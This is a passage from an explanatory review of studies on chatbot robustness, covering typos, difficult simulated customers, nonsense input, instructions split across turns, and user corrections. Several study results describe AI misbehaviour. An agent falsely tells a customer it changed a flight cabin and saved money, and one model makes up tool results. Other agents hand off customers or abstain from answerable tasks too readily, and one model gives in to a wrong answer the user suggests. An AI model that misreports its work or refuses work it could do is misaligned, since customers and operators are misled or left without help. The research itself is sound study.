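| Homophones | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Deleted words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

This ranking is not exact, because the researchers deleted up to half of the words but replaced at most 30% with homophones. None of the tasks involved advising a patient, and software that deletes scattered words leaves a different kind of gap from a person who forgets to mention a symptom.

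Some of the improvements were also accidental. The answer key labelled one abstract about gallbladder cancer as a digestive disease, but the model classified it as a tumour. When the researchers corrupted the words "carcinoma" and "cancer", the model chose the expected label, so losing the most important information in the text raised its score.

A chatbot can also respond to unclear input by declining to answer. *Evaluating Robustness in LLM-based Medical Chatbots* (Kumar, Reddy and Reddy, 2025) tested a system for community health workers in India. The system searches government training manuals for relevant passages and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model is prompted to answer only if the passages contain the answer, and otherwise to give a standard reply that asks the user to rephrase.

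The researchers turned 509 questions about subjects such as pregnancy and child health into nearly 49,000 altered versions and tested them on five models, including GPT-4o-mini. Altered questions produced 12–17% more "no answer" replies. Replacing words with similar-sounding ones caused the most, at 22–27%. Part of the problem was that the search, which ran before the model saw the question, found the right page less often.

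When the system did answer, its answers to altered questions were about as good as its answers to the originals. With GPT-4o-mini, both sets scored 0.73 out of 1 against the correct answers. This comparison leaves out the questions the system declined, which were probably the hardest to understand. But declining is much safer than giving a confident wrong answer, provided the health worker can rephrase the question successfully.

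The same instruction helped the models decline questions outside the chatbot's subject. GPT-4o-mini declined 532 of 533 questions on topics such as sport and banking, while the weakest model, Mistral-7B, declined 71%. GPT-4o-mini also had the largest increase in "no answer" replies when questions contained errors. Relaxing the instruction to help people who misspell words may therefore make the chatbot answer more questions it should decline.

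The researchers also recorded health workers in Uttar Pradesh asking questions in Hindi. Speech-recognition errors led to 4–8% more "no answer" replies. The errors were worst for medical terms, which are the most important words for the search. For example, the software transcribed "asphyxia" as "X physia" and "colostrum", a mother's first milk, as "chlorostem".

### Members of the public describing symptoms

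All these tests use prewritten messages, but Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had people write their own in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK each received one or two of ten medical scenarios and had to decide what care they needed and which conditions might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or health website.

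When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and significantly worse at naming conditions.

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of attempts on its own, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their final answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and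 people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

Tests with simulated patients did not show the size of this problem. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. However, the human participants were imagining an illness, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or much less clearly.

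A chatbot can reduce the first kind of loss by interviewing the user, as a doctor would. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms through the Fitbit app. The Google researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five prompts for Gemini 2.0 Flash. One prompt let the user lead and only restricted the conversation to health. Two told the model to ask standard questions, such as when the symptoms began and how severe they were. The other two let the model choose its own questions over a set number of turns.

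To measure accuracy, clinicians checked whether the model's five suggested diagnoses included the one the participant reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four interview prompts were about 28% more accurate on average than the prompt that let users lead. Since the groups differed only in their prompts, this is strong evidence that prompting the model to interview users improves accuracy. Accuracy was 77.5% when the model asked a short list of standard questions and 72.1% when it chose its own, a difference small enough to be chance.

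The clinicians assessed 517 conversations, all with people who had received a diagnosis and reported it, so the results may not hold for people who never saw a doctor. The study scored the model's list of diagnoses and did not measure what participants understood or did next. An interview can draw out a missing symptom, but many people in the UK trial failed to use a correct suggestion they were given.

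## Whether chatbots stay on task with curt, digressing, angry or incoherent users

Even without making typos, a customer can make a booking harder by asking for something the restaurant doesn't offer, chatting about a holiday or swearing at the chatbot. *Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. In the most careful simulated test, digressions did more harm than anger, and the strongest model lost only a few points with any one kind of difficult customer.

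### Four kinds of difficult customer

Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, drew on customer-service research and logs of real chatbot conversations to choose four user behaviours that make a task harder: impossible requests, digression, impatience and incomplete messages.

Such a test can easily be unfair. If an angry simulated customer never mentions the date, no chatbot could make the booking, and the failure reveals nothing about how it handles anger. Shim and colleagues therefore began with a cooperative customer, played by GPT-4.1-mini, and split the customer's goal into pieces such as the day and the number of people. A tracking model ticked off each piece as the customer mentioned it. If the customer tried to leave early, the software added the missing pieces to the message, and another check kept the customer in the conversation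 until the agent had finished. The difficult behaviour came on top:

- **Impossible requests:** A model adds three wishes that the agent's tools cannot fulfil, such as a hotel room with a garden view.
- **Digression:** The customer adds remarks or questions that have nothing to do with the task, and complains if the agent ignores them.
- **Impatience:** The customer may insult, threaten or hurry the agent when it reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each trigger makes an outburst more likely, and after the first one the customer stays cynical to the end.
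- **Incomplete messages:** The customer writes curtly ("Book train, 2") or sends a message too soon ("I want to res"). Anything lost this way counts as unsent, so the customer has to supply it later.

The researchers also checked each finished conversation and reran any in which the customer had not conveyed the whole goal. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, only 37 failed this check, and about half of those failures were mistakes by the checking model.

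Five prompted models served these customers in 157 scenarios from τ-bench and 89 from MultiWOZ, a set of restaurant, hotel, train and taxi bookings. Each scenario ran four times. A model succeeded if it left the database in the correct state within 30 steps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Test and model | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
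|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ: GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 | 89.3 | 89.3 | 90.7 | 88.2 |
| MultiWOZ: Qwen3-235B | 77.8 | 62.4 | 57.3 | 69.4 | 69.9 |
| MultiWOZ: Llama-3.1-70B | 62.6 | 54.8 | 49.4 | 47.5 | 48.6 |
| MultiWOZ: Qwen3-30B | 48.3 | 47.2 | 27.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| MultiWOZ: GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 | 16.9 | 9.8 | 26.7 | 14.7 |
| τ-bench: GPT-4.1-mini | 45.5 | 41.7 | 39.5 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| τ-bench: Qwen3-235B | 41.4 | 36.8 | 32.3 | 37.6 | 39.3 |
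| τ-bench: Llama-3.1-70B | 21.8 | 18.5 | 14.7 | 17.8 | 16.4 |
| τ-bench: Qwen3-30B | 27.9 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 24.8 | 30.1 |
| τ-bench: GPT-4.1-nano | 12.0 | 10.0 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.0 |

Averaged over the ten rows, digression reduced successes by 29%, incomplete messages by 18%, impossible requests by 12% and impatience by 11%. The weakest models raise these averages, because a fall from 23.6% to 9.8% counts as a loss of more than half. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate never fell by more than 6 points. On MultiWOZ, it did better with the customers it handled worst than any other model did with cooperative ones, so a developer with similar tasks would gain more from choosing a better model than from making customers easier to serve.

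### How the conversations fail

Agents more often failed to book anything when customers digressed. Qwen3-235B left out 59 MultiWOZ bookings with cooperative customers and 189 with digressing ones. Some of the failures occurred because the simulated customers complained when agents ignored their digressions. GPT-4.1-nano received the most complaints, and the share of its MultiWOZ conversations that ran out of steps rose from 15% to 44%. But raising the limit to 50 steps did not close the gap. Qwen3-30B then succeeded 34.6% of the time with digressing customers and 47.8% with cooperative ones. The complaints are also a feature of the simulator, and real customers might not mind if an agent ignored their small talk.

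When users made impossible requests, several agents looked up the same documentation repeatedly, apparently searching for an option that did not exist. GPT-4.1-mini's repeated look-ups rose from 0.02 to 0.57 per MultiWOZ conversation. Qwen3-235B seldom repeated look-ups but made up tool results more often, 1.13 times per conversation instead of 0.33. Made-up results are more dangerous because the customer may leave believing that a room with a garden view has been reserved when it has not.

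Agents apologized more often when customers were impatient. The share of MultiWOZ messages containing an apology rose from 1% to 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3% to 25% for Qwen3-30B. Shim and colleagues argue that apologies use up steps and prolong the wait, which makes the customer angrier. That is plausible, but their results for GPT-4.1-nano don't fit it well. That model apologized more than any other on MultiWOZ, in 36% of its messages, and succeeded slightly more often with impatient customers than with cooperative ones.

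When messages were incomplete, agents also called tools with parameters that did not exist. Qwen3-30B did this 6.4 times per MultiWOZ conversation, up from 4.8. On τ-bench the mistake almost disappeared, and incomplete messages reduced successes by about 11% on average, compared with 24% on MultiWOZ. The τ-bench system prompt contains the full documentation for every tool, while the MultiWOZ agents had to look it up. The two tests differ in other ways too, but moving the documentation into the prompt is easy to try.

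### Two behaviours at once

A real customer can be both curt and unreasonable, so Shim and colleagues also combined the behaviours in pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. The worst pair on MultiWOZ was digression with incomplete messages. If each behaviour had removed its usual share of successes independently, the success rate would have been

92.7% × (89.3 / 92.7) × (88.2 / 92.7) ≈ 85%

The actual figure was 76.1%. On τ-bench, the worst pair was impatience with digression, at 33.8%, compared with about 39% from the same calculation. One possible reason is that when one part of a message is troublesome, an agent can usually rely on the rest, but two behaviours together leave less to rely on.

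Shim and colleagues consider these two pairs less natural than the others, since people in a hurry rarely chat. A pair they consider realistic, an impatient customer who demands the impossible, gave 82.3% on MultiWOZ and 40.9% on τ-bench. These losses are smaller than those from the two less natural pairs, but larger than GPT-4.1-mini's losses from either behaviour alone.

Simply prompting the simulator to show these behaviours would have hidden most of this. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded on 87.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks with a prompt-only customer who digressed and sent incomplete messages. Annotators judged the full simulator more realistic than the prompt-only one in about 70% of comparisons, but this does not show that it resembles people. Zhou and colleagues found on τ-bench that even good simulators differ from human customers.

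### The exit to a human

The τ-bench agents can normally transfer a customer to a human. Shim and colleagues removed this option because agents had overused it in an earlier trial. They also removed the eight scenarios in which a transfer is the correct outcome. The table shows what share of 240 conversations each agent transferred in that trial.

| Customer | GPT-4.1-mini | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
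|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 7% | 7% | 11% |
| Making impossible requests | 24% | 16% | 33% |
| Impatient | 36% | 23% | 31% |

The main tests didn't let the chatbot transfer customers to a person, so that the results would also apply to services without that option. For the many services that do allow transfers, the results look too good. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench barely changed with impatient customers (45.1% against 45.5%), but when it could transfer them, it did so 36% of the time. A transfer is the right answer in only about 5% of the benchmark's tasks. Some angry customers would be glad to reach a person, but the company would then be paying staff to do work that the chatbot could have attempted.

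### Small models trained on polite customers

Companies often fine-tune a small model to save money. To test how this affects robustness, Shim and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,308 successful conversations between GPT-4.1-mini and simulated customers. In one version all the customers were cooperative, and in another 40% were cooperative and each difficult behaviour made up 15%. The last row gives the results for GPT-4.1-mini with only a prompt, taken from the main MultiWOZ test.

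| Agent | Cooperative | Impossible requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cooperative customers | 91.6% | 61.2% | 83.1% | 85.1% | 73.0% |
| Trained on the mixture | 93.5% | 85.7% | 87.4% | 89.6% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted | 92.7% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% | 88.2% |

The small models that Shim and colleagues trained had mostly succeeded less than 4% of the time before training, so even practice with polite customers helped greatly. But the model still handled impossible requests badly. It had seen almost no examples of refusing one, and it repeated its look-ups 1.86 times per conversation instead of 0.07. The mixture fixed most of this without lowering success with cooperative customers. Doubling the share of incomplete messages raised that score to 82.3% but lowered success with most other customers by about 2 points.

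This is better evidence for training on difficult users than the experiments by Bao and colleagues, in which training with unclear users gave no advantage over training with clear ones. The results may differ because chatbots have to refuse customers who want the impossible, and cooperative conversations rarely include refusals. When a customer's messages are missing sentences, the chatbot only has to ask more questions to make the same booking. However, the same simulator produced both the training and the test customers, so some of the gain may not carry over to people.

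The bottom row somewhat weakens the case for training. The larger model, which was only prompted, beat the fine-tuned one on all four difficult behaviours. Fine-tuning here gave a smaller, cheaper model most of the robustness that the larger one already had.

### Customers with a steady temper

Another weakness of prompted simulators is that the trait they are told to show fades during the conversation. He, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, had language models play impatient, confused, sceptical and incoherent customers over ten turns. When a prompt described the trait, human annotators judged that it had faded by the end of 94% of conversations.

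The researchers therefore changed the simulator's internal activity instead of its instructions. They took four pairs of conversations that differed only in, say, how impatient the customer was. For each pair, they recorded the model's internal state at one layer, averaged over the tokens, and subtracted the calm version from the impatient one. The average of the four differences is a direction, v, that represents impatience. As the model writes the customer's messages, the software changes its internal state h at that layer:

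h → h + αv

A larger α makes the customer more impatient. The impatience then faded in only 23% of conversations and grew stronger in 52%, as a real customer's annoyance might.

He et al. used Llama-3.1-8B to play the customer and extended τ-bench to telecom and telehealth tasks. The table shows the relative change in each agent's success rate, averaged over the four traits.

| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom and telehealth |
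|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | −13% | −2% | −6% |
| GPT-4o | −6% | −28% | −13% |
| Kimi K2 | −9% | −30% | −12% |
| GPT-5 | −20% | −40% | −20% |

Confusion did the most harm on average across all agents and domains (−22%), followed by impatience (−18%), scepticism (−14%) and incoherence (−12%). No trait was the worst for every agent and domain. The largest single loss was 63%, for GPT-5 with impatient retail customers. GPT-5's results exceed the average loss of 4–20% given in the abstract.

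In one task, a customer with money trouble wanted to downgrade all business-class flights to economy. With the ordinary simulated customer, Kimi K2 listed five reservations, asked for confirmation and succeeded. It failed with the sceptical customer. In that transcript, the customer objected to giving details, and the agent made matters worse by offering to "upgrade" the customer to economy. It later sent an update for one reservation with the cabin still set to business, then told the customer it had changed the cabin to economy and saved them $6,594.

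Losses as large as GPT-5's are hard to reconcile with the results of Shim and colleagues, in which customers' impatience hardly affected the strongest agent. Differences between the two studies' customers probably explain much of the discrepancy. Shim's impatient customers always conveyed their whole goal, but He and colleagues do not report ensuring this. If a customer leaves without giving a reservation number, the agent cannot complete the task. Llama-3.1-8B played the customer adequately before the researchers altered its internal state, but the alteration may also have made it worse at explaining what the customer wanted.

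In a second test, the altered model rewrote 200 tool-use tasks in the style of difficult users. GPT-4o lost 56% of its successes and Kimi K2 lost 66%. The same doubt applies to these results, because Hu and colleagues' condensed questions showed that a rewriting model easily drops details that the answer depends on.

### A customer-support agent from 2026

A more recent model did much better, though on easier tasks. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent based on GPT-5.2 with simulated customers who were impatient, aggressive, anxious or analytical. The five tasks included cancelling pending payments and withdrawing money to a bank account. The researchers ran each of 19 combinations of task and customer 16 times.

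The agent reached the goal in about 294 of the 304 runs, or 97%. It failed about five times in 80 runs with aggressive customers, three times in 80 with analytical ones, twice in 80 with anxious ones and never in 64 with impatient ones. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless conclude that personality predicts failure, based on a separate set of single runs graded by a model judge. The judge marked only two of the 19 conversations as failures, one with an impatient customer and one with an aggressive customer, both when the task was to fetch recent transactions. In the repeated runs, the agent completed that task for the impatient customer all 16 times. The anxious customer did make one conversation longer, taking all 15 allowed steps to pay pending bills when the impatient customer needed three. The researchers have not checked the personalities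 against real people, and a customer who is rude but clear may be easy to serve.

### Messages that make no sense

The incoherent customers in these tests still had a request. He and colleagues also fine-tuned some simulated customers for comparison, and the instructions for the incoherent ones called for contradictions and jumps in logic but required the main request to stay recognizable. A stream of messages with no request at all is a harder case.

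Howell, in *LLM Chatbots Vulnerable to Simple Bot Manipulation*, describes an experiment in which four very simple programs each exchanged 1,000 messages with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024:

| Program | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Asked the same question about cheeseburgers every time | Within 20 exchanges it was repeating a single word, and it later gave empty replies |
| Sent random passages from Star Trek scripts | Gave 1,000 different replies, some answering questions about the script and some adding scenes |
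| Asked random questions, often built from the model's own words | Gave 1,000 different replies |
| Asked "what do you mean by" some part of the last reply | Kept replying, with some repeats after about 700 exchanges |

A person would have given up on any of these conversations early. The experiment doesn't establish the article's claim that the model cannot tell whether a conversation has meaning. Nobody gave the model a task, so it was sensible for it to continue a Star Trek scene when it was sent one. Nobody asked it after 50 messages whether the other party was making sense, and GPT-3 had pointed out nonsense only when prompted to. The model also couldn't leave, because the software requested another reply every time, and the closest it could come to silence was an empty reply.

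Other models respond differently to empty conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which a user repeatedly sends only "hi". According to *Section 7*, a summary of that part of the card, Claude Opus 4 listed a fun fact for each number, Opus 4.6 wrote musical parodies and Mythos Preview made up elaborate stories. Claude Sonnet 3.5 warned that it would stop responding and then answered only "[No response]", which is still a reply that the company running the chatbot pays for. These were mostly one-off trials, but they suggest that endless cheerful replies are typical of particular models rather than inevitable in all language models.

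Whether the habit is a strength depends on the chatbot's purpose. For a companion or a game, 1,000 varied replies to random text could count as a success, since somebody may be enjoying them. For the booking chatbot, they would be a failure even if every reply were polite and coherent, because it would still not have collected the part of town. Counting the details collected would reveal this failure, which a coherence score would miss. In Howell's account, the model also took between 50,000 and six million times as long to write each message as the simple programs did, so anyone could run up a chatbot's computing bill while spending almost nothing themselves.

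### When to steer back, hand over or stop

A good response depends on what the customer has left usable. For the booking chatbot, these seem the most sensible choices:

| Customer's message | Response |
|---|---|
| "4, fri, west" | Answer: note all three details and ask for the cuisine |
| "I want to res" | Ask one short question |
| A demand for a sea view in an inland town | Say once that there isn't one, then continue with the booking |
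| A story about a holiday | Steer back: reply in a sentence and ask the next question in the same message |
| Insults after a failed booking | Apologize once and try the next step; hand over if the customer asks for a person or the step fails again |
| Several messages in a row that make no sense | Ask again more simply, then give a phone number and stop |

The last row is the hardest to get right, because one senseless message proves little. The customer may have typed into the wrong window or handed the phone to a toddler. Suppose that 90% of the people who send such a message are real customers, that a real customer's next message makes sense 60% of the time, and that the other 10% are bots or pranksters who never make sense. After n further senseless messages, the chance that a real customer is there is

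(0.9 × 0.4ⁿ) / (0.9 × 0.4ⁿ + 0.1)

This chance is 78% after one message, 37% after three and 8% after five. The numbers are invented, but the chance falls quickly under most reasonable assumptions, so the chatbot should be patient for a few messages and then stop. It does not need to decide whether any single message is nonsense, because ordinary software can count the messages since the customer last supplied a detail or asked a relevant question.

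The limit should depend on how much harm a mistake could do. A restaurant chatbot that stops too early loses a booking. A health chatbot might be talking to someone whose confused messages are a symptom, so it should direct that person to emergency help or a human rather than just stop replying.

Letting the model alone decide when to end or transfer a conversation is risky, since Llama 3.1 never left its conversations and GPT-4.1-mini transferred too many customers. A developer can instead let the model propose an ending and have software check it, for instance by allowing a transfer only after a failed attempt or an explicit request. *roleplaying by llm* (2024), a developer's account of building conversational games, points out that a model can readily signal that a conversation should finish, but the software then needs somewhere to send the player. A restaurant's chatbot could save a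 half-finished booking for the customer to return to later.

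## Whether chatbots recover when information arrives in pieces or is corrected

Even a patient, clear customer rarely puts every detail into the first message. Someone might ask for a table on Friday, mention two messages later that there will be four people, and then remember that a fifth is coming. The chatbot has to combine all this into one booking. Models do much worse at this than when they get the same details in a single message. Training can close most of the gap in small models, but in the newer models tested in 2026, the gap has nearly closed only for programming.

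### A problem in five messages

Laban and Hayashi measured the effect by cutting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One of these asks how long Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The pieces are roughly:

1. How long will it be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. The fight is with his sister.
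3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The simulated user starts with the question and then reveals at most one more piece per message. A model that answers after the fourth piece will probably calculate 60 / 20 = 3 hours. When the user later mentions the melting, the model has to abandon that answer and recalculate.

Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times per instruction in each format, producing more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task it attempted when the information came in pieces. They summarize this as a fall from about 90% to 65%. Their detailed results show a bigger loss, with models keeping on average only 61% of their score on the complete instructions.

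Splitting an instruction also rewords it, and the new wording could be harder to understand. To check this, Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the pieces at once as a bulleted list. The models then kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. These are GPT-4.1's scores out of 100:

| Task | Complete instruction | All pieces in one list | One piece per message |
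|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The models mainly became less reliable. Aptitude, their score in their best runs, fell by 16%, while unreliability, the gap between their best and worst runs, rose by 112%. Good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. Laban and Hayashi therefore recommend that a user who gets a wrong answer ask the model to collect everything the user has told it, then paste the result into a new conversation.

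Splitting the information into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But translation did not get worse when each message added two more sentences to translate. New sentences leave the translation of the old ones mostly unchanged, whereas learning that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer. A restaurant booking is somewhere in between. The day does not affect the number of people, but a chatbot that starts looking for tables after the first message may have to search again after every new detail.

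The experiment also measured only the models' default behaviour. The system prompt gave background such as a list of tools, but it did not mention that details might be missing or tell the model to ask for them. A booking chatbot's prompt normally lists the details to collect, which should make early guesses less likely.

### Why the models get lost

Laban and Hayashi propose four causes. The first is that models answer too early. In the maths and code tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The second is that models build on their failed attempts instead of starting over. Even when the final programs were correct, they were 27% longer than correct programs written from the complete instruction.

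The models also made less use of information from the middle of the conversation. When they summarized documents that arrived over eight messages, 20% of their citations were to documents from the last message, compared with 8% for the second or third. Longer replies were associated with worse results on five of the six tasks, perhaps because they contain more assumptions that the model later treats as facts.

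Some of these patterns could be effects of getting lost rather than causes. A model may write more because it is already lost, for example. The comparison of early and late answers also mixes easy problems with hard ones.

A test in which the user repeated information gives better evidence that the earlier turns hurt performance. GPT-4o averaged 90.9% across four tasks when it got the list of pieces in a new conversation, and 76.6% when it got the same list at the end of a conversation that had already delivered the pieces one by one. The last message contained everything it needed in both cases, so the earlier turns apparently lowered its average by about 14 points.

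GPT-4o scored 59.1% without the final list, so restating everything helped a lot. But software cannot predict which message will be the user's last, so a practical version has to repeat all the details so far in every message. This raised GPT-4o's score only to 65.3%, recovering about a fifth of its loss relative to complete instructions. For GPT-4o-mini, it recovered just under a third.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, helped even less. Setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on complete instructions from 17.8 to 2.8, but with information in pieces, unreliability was still about 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Even at zero, a little randomness remains in practice, and one different word early in a conversation can change every later turn.

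### Whether the user's messages are to blame

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that early guesses are reasonable. Companies train models to be helpful, so a model offers a provisional answer instead of asking question after question. The trouble starts when the user ignores a wrong guess and simply adds the next detail, which the model takes as approval. Liu and colleagues divide the model's task into two parts:

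chance of a right answer = sum over possible meanings of (chance that the model infers that meaning × chance that it then completes the task correctly)

They argue that conversation damages the first part but barely affects the second. They also claim that larger models cannot solve the problem, because the user's fragments leave out information that no model could recover.

That last claim does not fit the experiment. By the final message, the simulated user has supplied every detail, and models do well when they get those details as a list. A better model could therefore in principle use them.

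The proposed remedy is a mediator, a second model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. Another model writes general rules for the mediator, based on the differences between failed conversations and the complete instructions for the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. One rule is that a user who has not explicitly approved a solution is not satisfied with it.

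Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on four of the original tasks. They also put the pieces in a logical order, since a random order can make a conversation needlessly confusing.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

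The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. GPT-5.2 needed the mediator as much as the older models did. Without it, GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-4o-mini. An ordinary summary of the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only to 54.7%, and a memory system that looked up facts from earlier turns raised it to 56.5%.

These results do not show which explanation is right. The mediator clarifies what the user wants, but it also keeps the assistant from seeing its own failed attempts, which Laban and Hayashi would expect to help. One rule the mediator learned was to ignore the AI's responses when collecting facts.

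*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) offers some further evidence that a model's own earlier replies make it less accurate. When software left GPT-5-mini's earlier replies out of the transcript, its accuracy rose by 25 points in maths and 58 in code. The researchers had chosen problems that the model often failed with the full transcript, so these gains are larger than a typical user would see.

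A mediator can also misinterpret users, just as Zhang and Yu's rewriting can misinterpret customers' messages. Liu and colleagues present the mediator as a way to learn an individual's habits of expression, but they acknowledge that the simulated users they tested it with all behaved in much the same way.

### Training models to wait

If models answer too soon, training could reward them for not answering while information is missing. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on maths and code problems split into pieces. In most training conversations, the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the others, the user withheld some pieces, and the model earned a reward for replying "Abstain". Training began with complete problems, then split them into more pieces as the model improved.

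When information came in pieces instead of as a list, Qwen3-8B kept 62.6% of its score before training and 75.1% after. The share of unsolvable conversations it identified as not yet answerable rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. With information in pieces, its accuracy rose from 72.8% to 82.2% in maths, but only from 48.5% to 52.3% in calls to software tools, the task most like making a booking.

The balance between the two rewards was delicate. Li and colleagues varied it with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B:

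| Practice conversations that rewarded abstaining | Share of list score kept | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Abstaining is much easier to learn than solving problems, so the model stopped trying to answer when it got too many rewards for abstaining. A customer would also find "Abstain" less useful than a question about the missing detail.

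Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models to ask such questions. They first fine-tuned each model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for a missing detail until it has everything. Then they used the model as its own teacher, so they didn't need a stronger one. One copy was given all the pieces as a list, and another was given them over a conversation. Training adjusted the second copy until it gave each word of the final answer close to the same probability as the first copy did.

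They also tried simply instructing untrained models to wait until the user had stated every necessary value. The table shows accuracy in maths.

| Model | List | Pieces, untrained | Pieces, told to wait | Pieces, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.2% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 44.7% | 31.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.0% | 58.9% | 54.1% | 78.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 82.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% | 77.1% |
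| Phi-4 (14B) | 89.4% | 61.2% | 67.9% | 82.4% |

The trained models reached 92–100% of their original scores with a list. Training also shortened most models' conversations, by up to a third, because the models no longer wrote long solutions to half-stated problems. However, the smallest model scored 7.6 points lower after training when it got a list. With at most 201 further examples per task, the models also recovered most of their losses in database queries and tool calls.

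This is strong evidence for training small models, and it compares training with a prompt unusually directly. The instruction to wait improved the two largest models by about 7 points each but made the three smallest worse, possibly because they kept waiting after they had all the information. Even without the instruction, Llama-3.1-8B never attempted an answer in 22% of conversations, although the user had revealed every piece. All five models are small by current standards, and a larger one might gain more from the same instruction.

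### When users correct themselves or challenge an answer

Chen, Wu and Leskovec also tested conversations in which the simulated user states a false value and later corrects it. For example, the user might say that a pair of shoes costs $250, then correct the price to $320. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved the problem in 139 of 200 such conversations (69.5%), compared with 142 of 200 (71.0%) on the same problems without false values.

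The model evidently coped well with clear corrections, but the test ran only 20 problems, ten times each, so it could easily have missed a real drop of several points. It also did not include the untrained model, which might have handled the corrections about as well relative to its own score.

Users may also doubt the chatbot's answer, rightly or wrongly. Linguists use the term "repair" for the ways people fix misunderstandings in conversation. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested whether repair works with five models. They asked the models 2,511 answerable maths questions and 2,600 unanswerable ones, which lacked a necessary fact or made no sense. Every model got more than half of the unanswerable questions wrong, usually by giving a number.

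The researchers then replied to each answer in three ways. They asked whether the model was sure, asked whether it was sure of that particular answer, or suggested the answer should be 36, which was always wrong. The ranges below cover all three replies unless the table indicates otherwise.

| Model | Correct answers kept, answerable questions | Wrong answers kept, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
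| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | 73.1–76.7% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | 76.7–92.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 43.0–48.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B version | 56.6–69.1% | 43.5–51.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1–92.2% | About 40% (first two replies) |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 rarely gave up a correct answer, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answers far more readily and abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks like the best compromise except when the user suggests a number. It then gave the suggested answer, 36, to 1,127 of the unanswerable questions (43%), and it corrected 13% of its wrong answers, compared with at least 34% after the other two user replies. GPT-4o did not tend to adopt the suggestion.

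These rates may not carry over directly to a booking. The maths follow-ups contained no new evidence, so a model had to choose between its own calculation and the user's doubt. A customer who writes "no, west side" knows where they want to eat, so the chatbot should almost always accept the correction. It should check corrections about the restaurant itself, such as a claim that it opens on Mondays, because the customer may be wrong. The study did not test whether models distinguish between these two kinds of correction.

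### Newer models

By early 2026, the average loss had shrunk from 39% to 33% in a retest by Laban's team, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10–20%.

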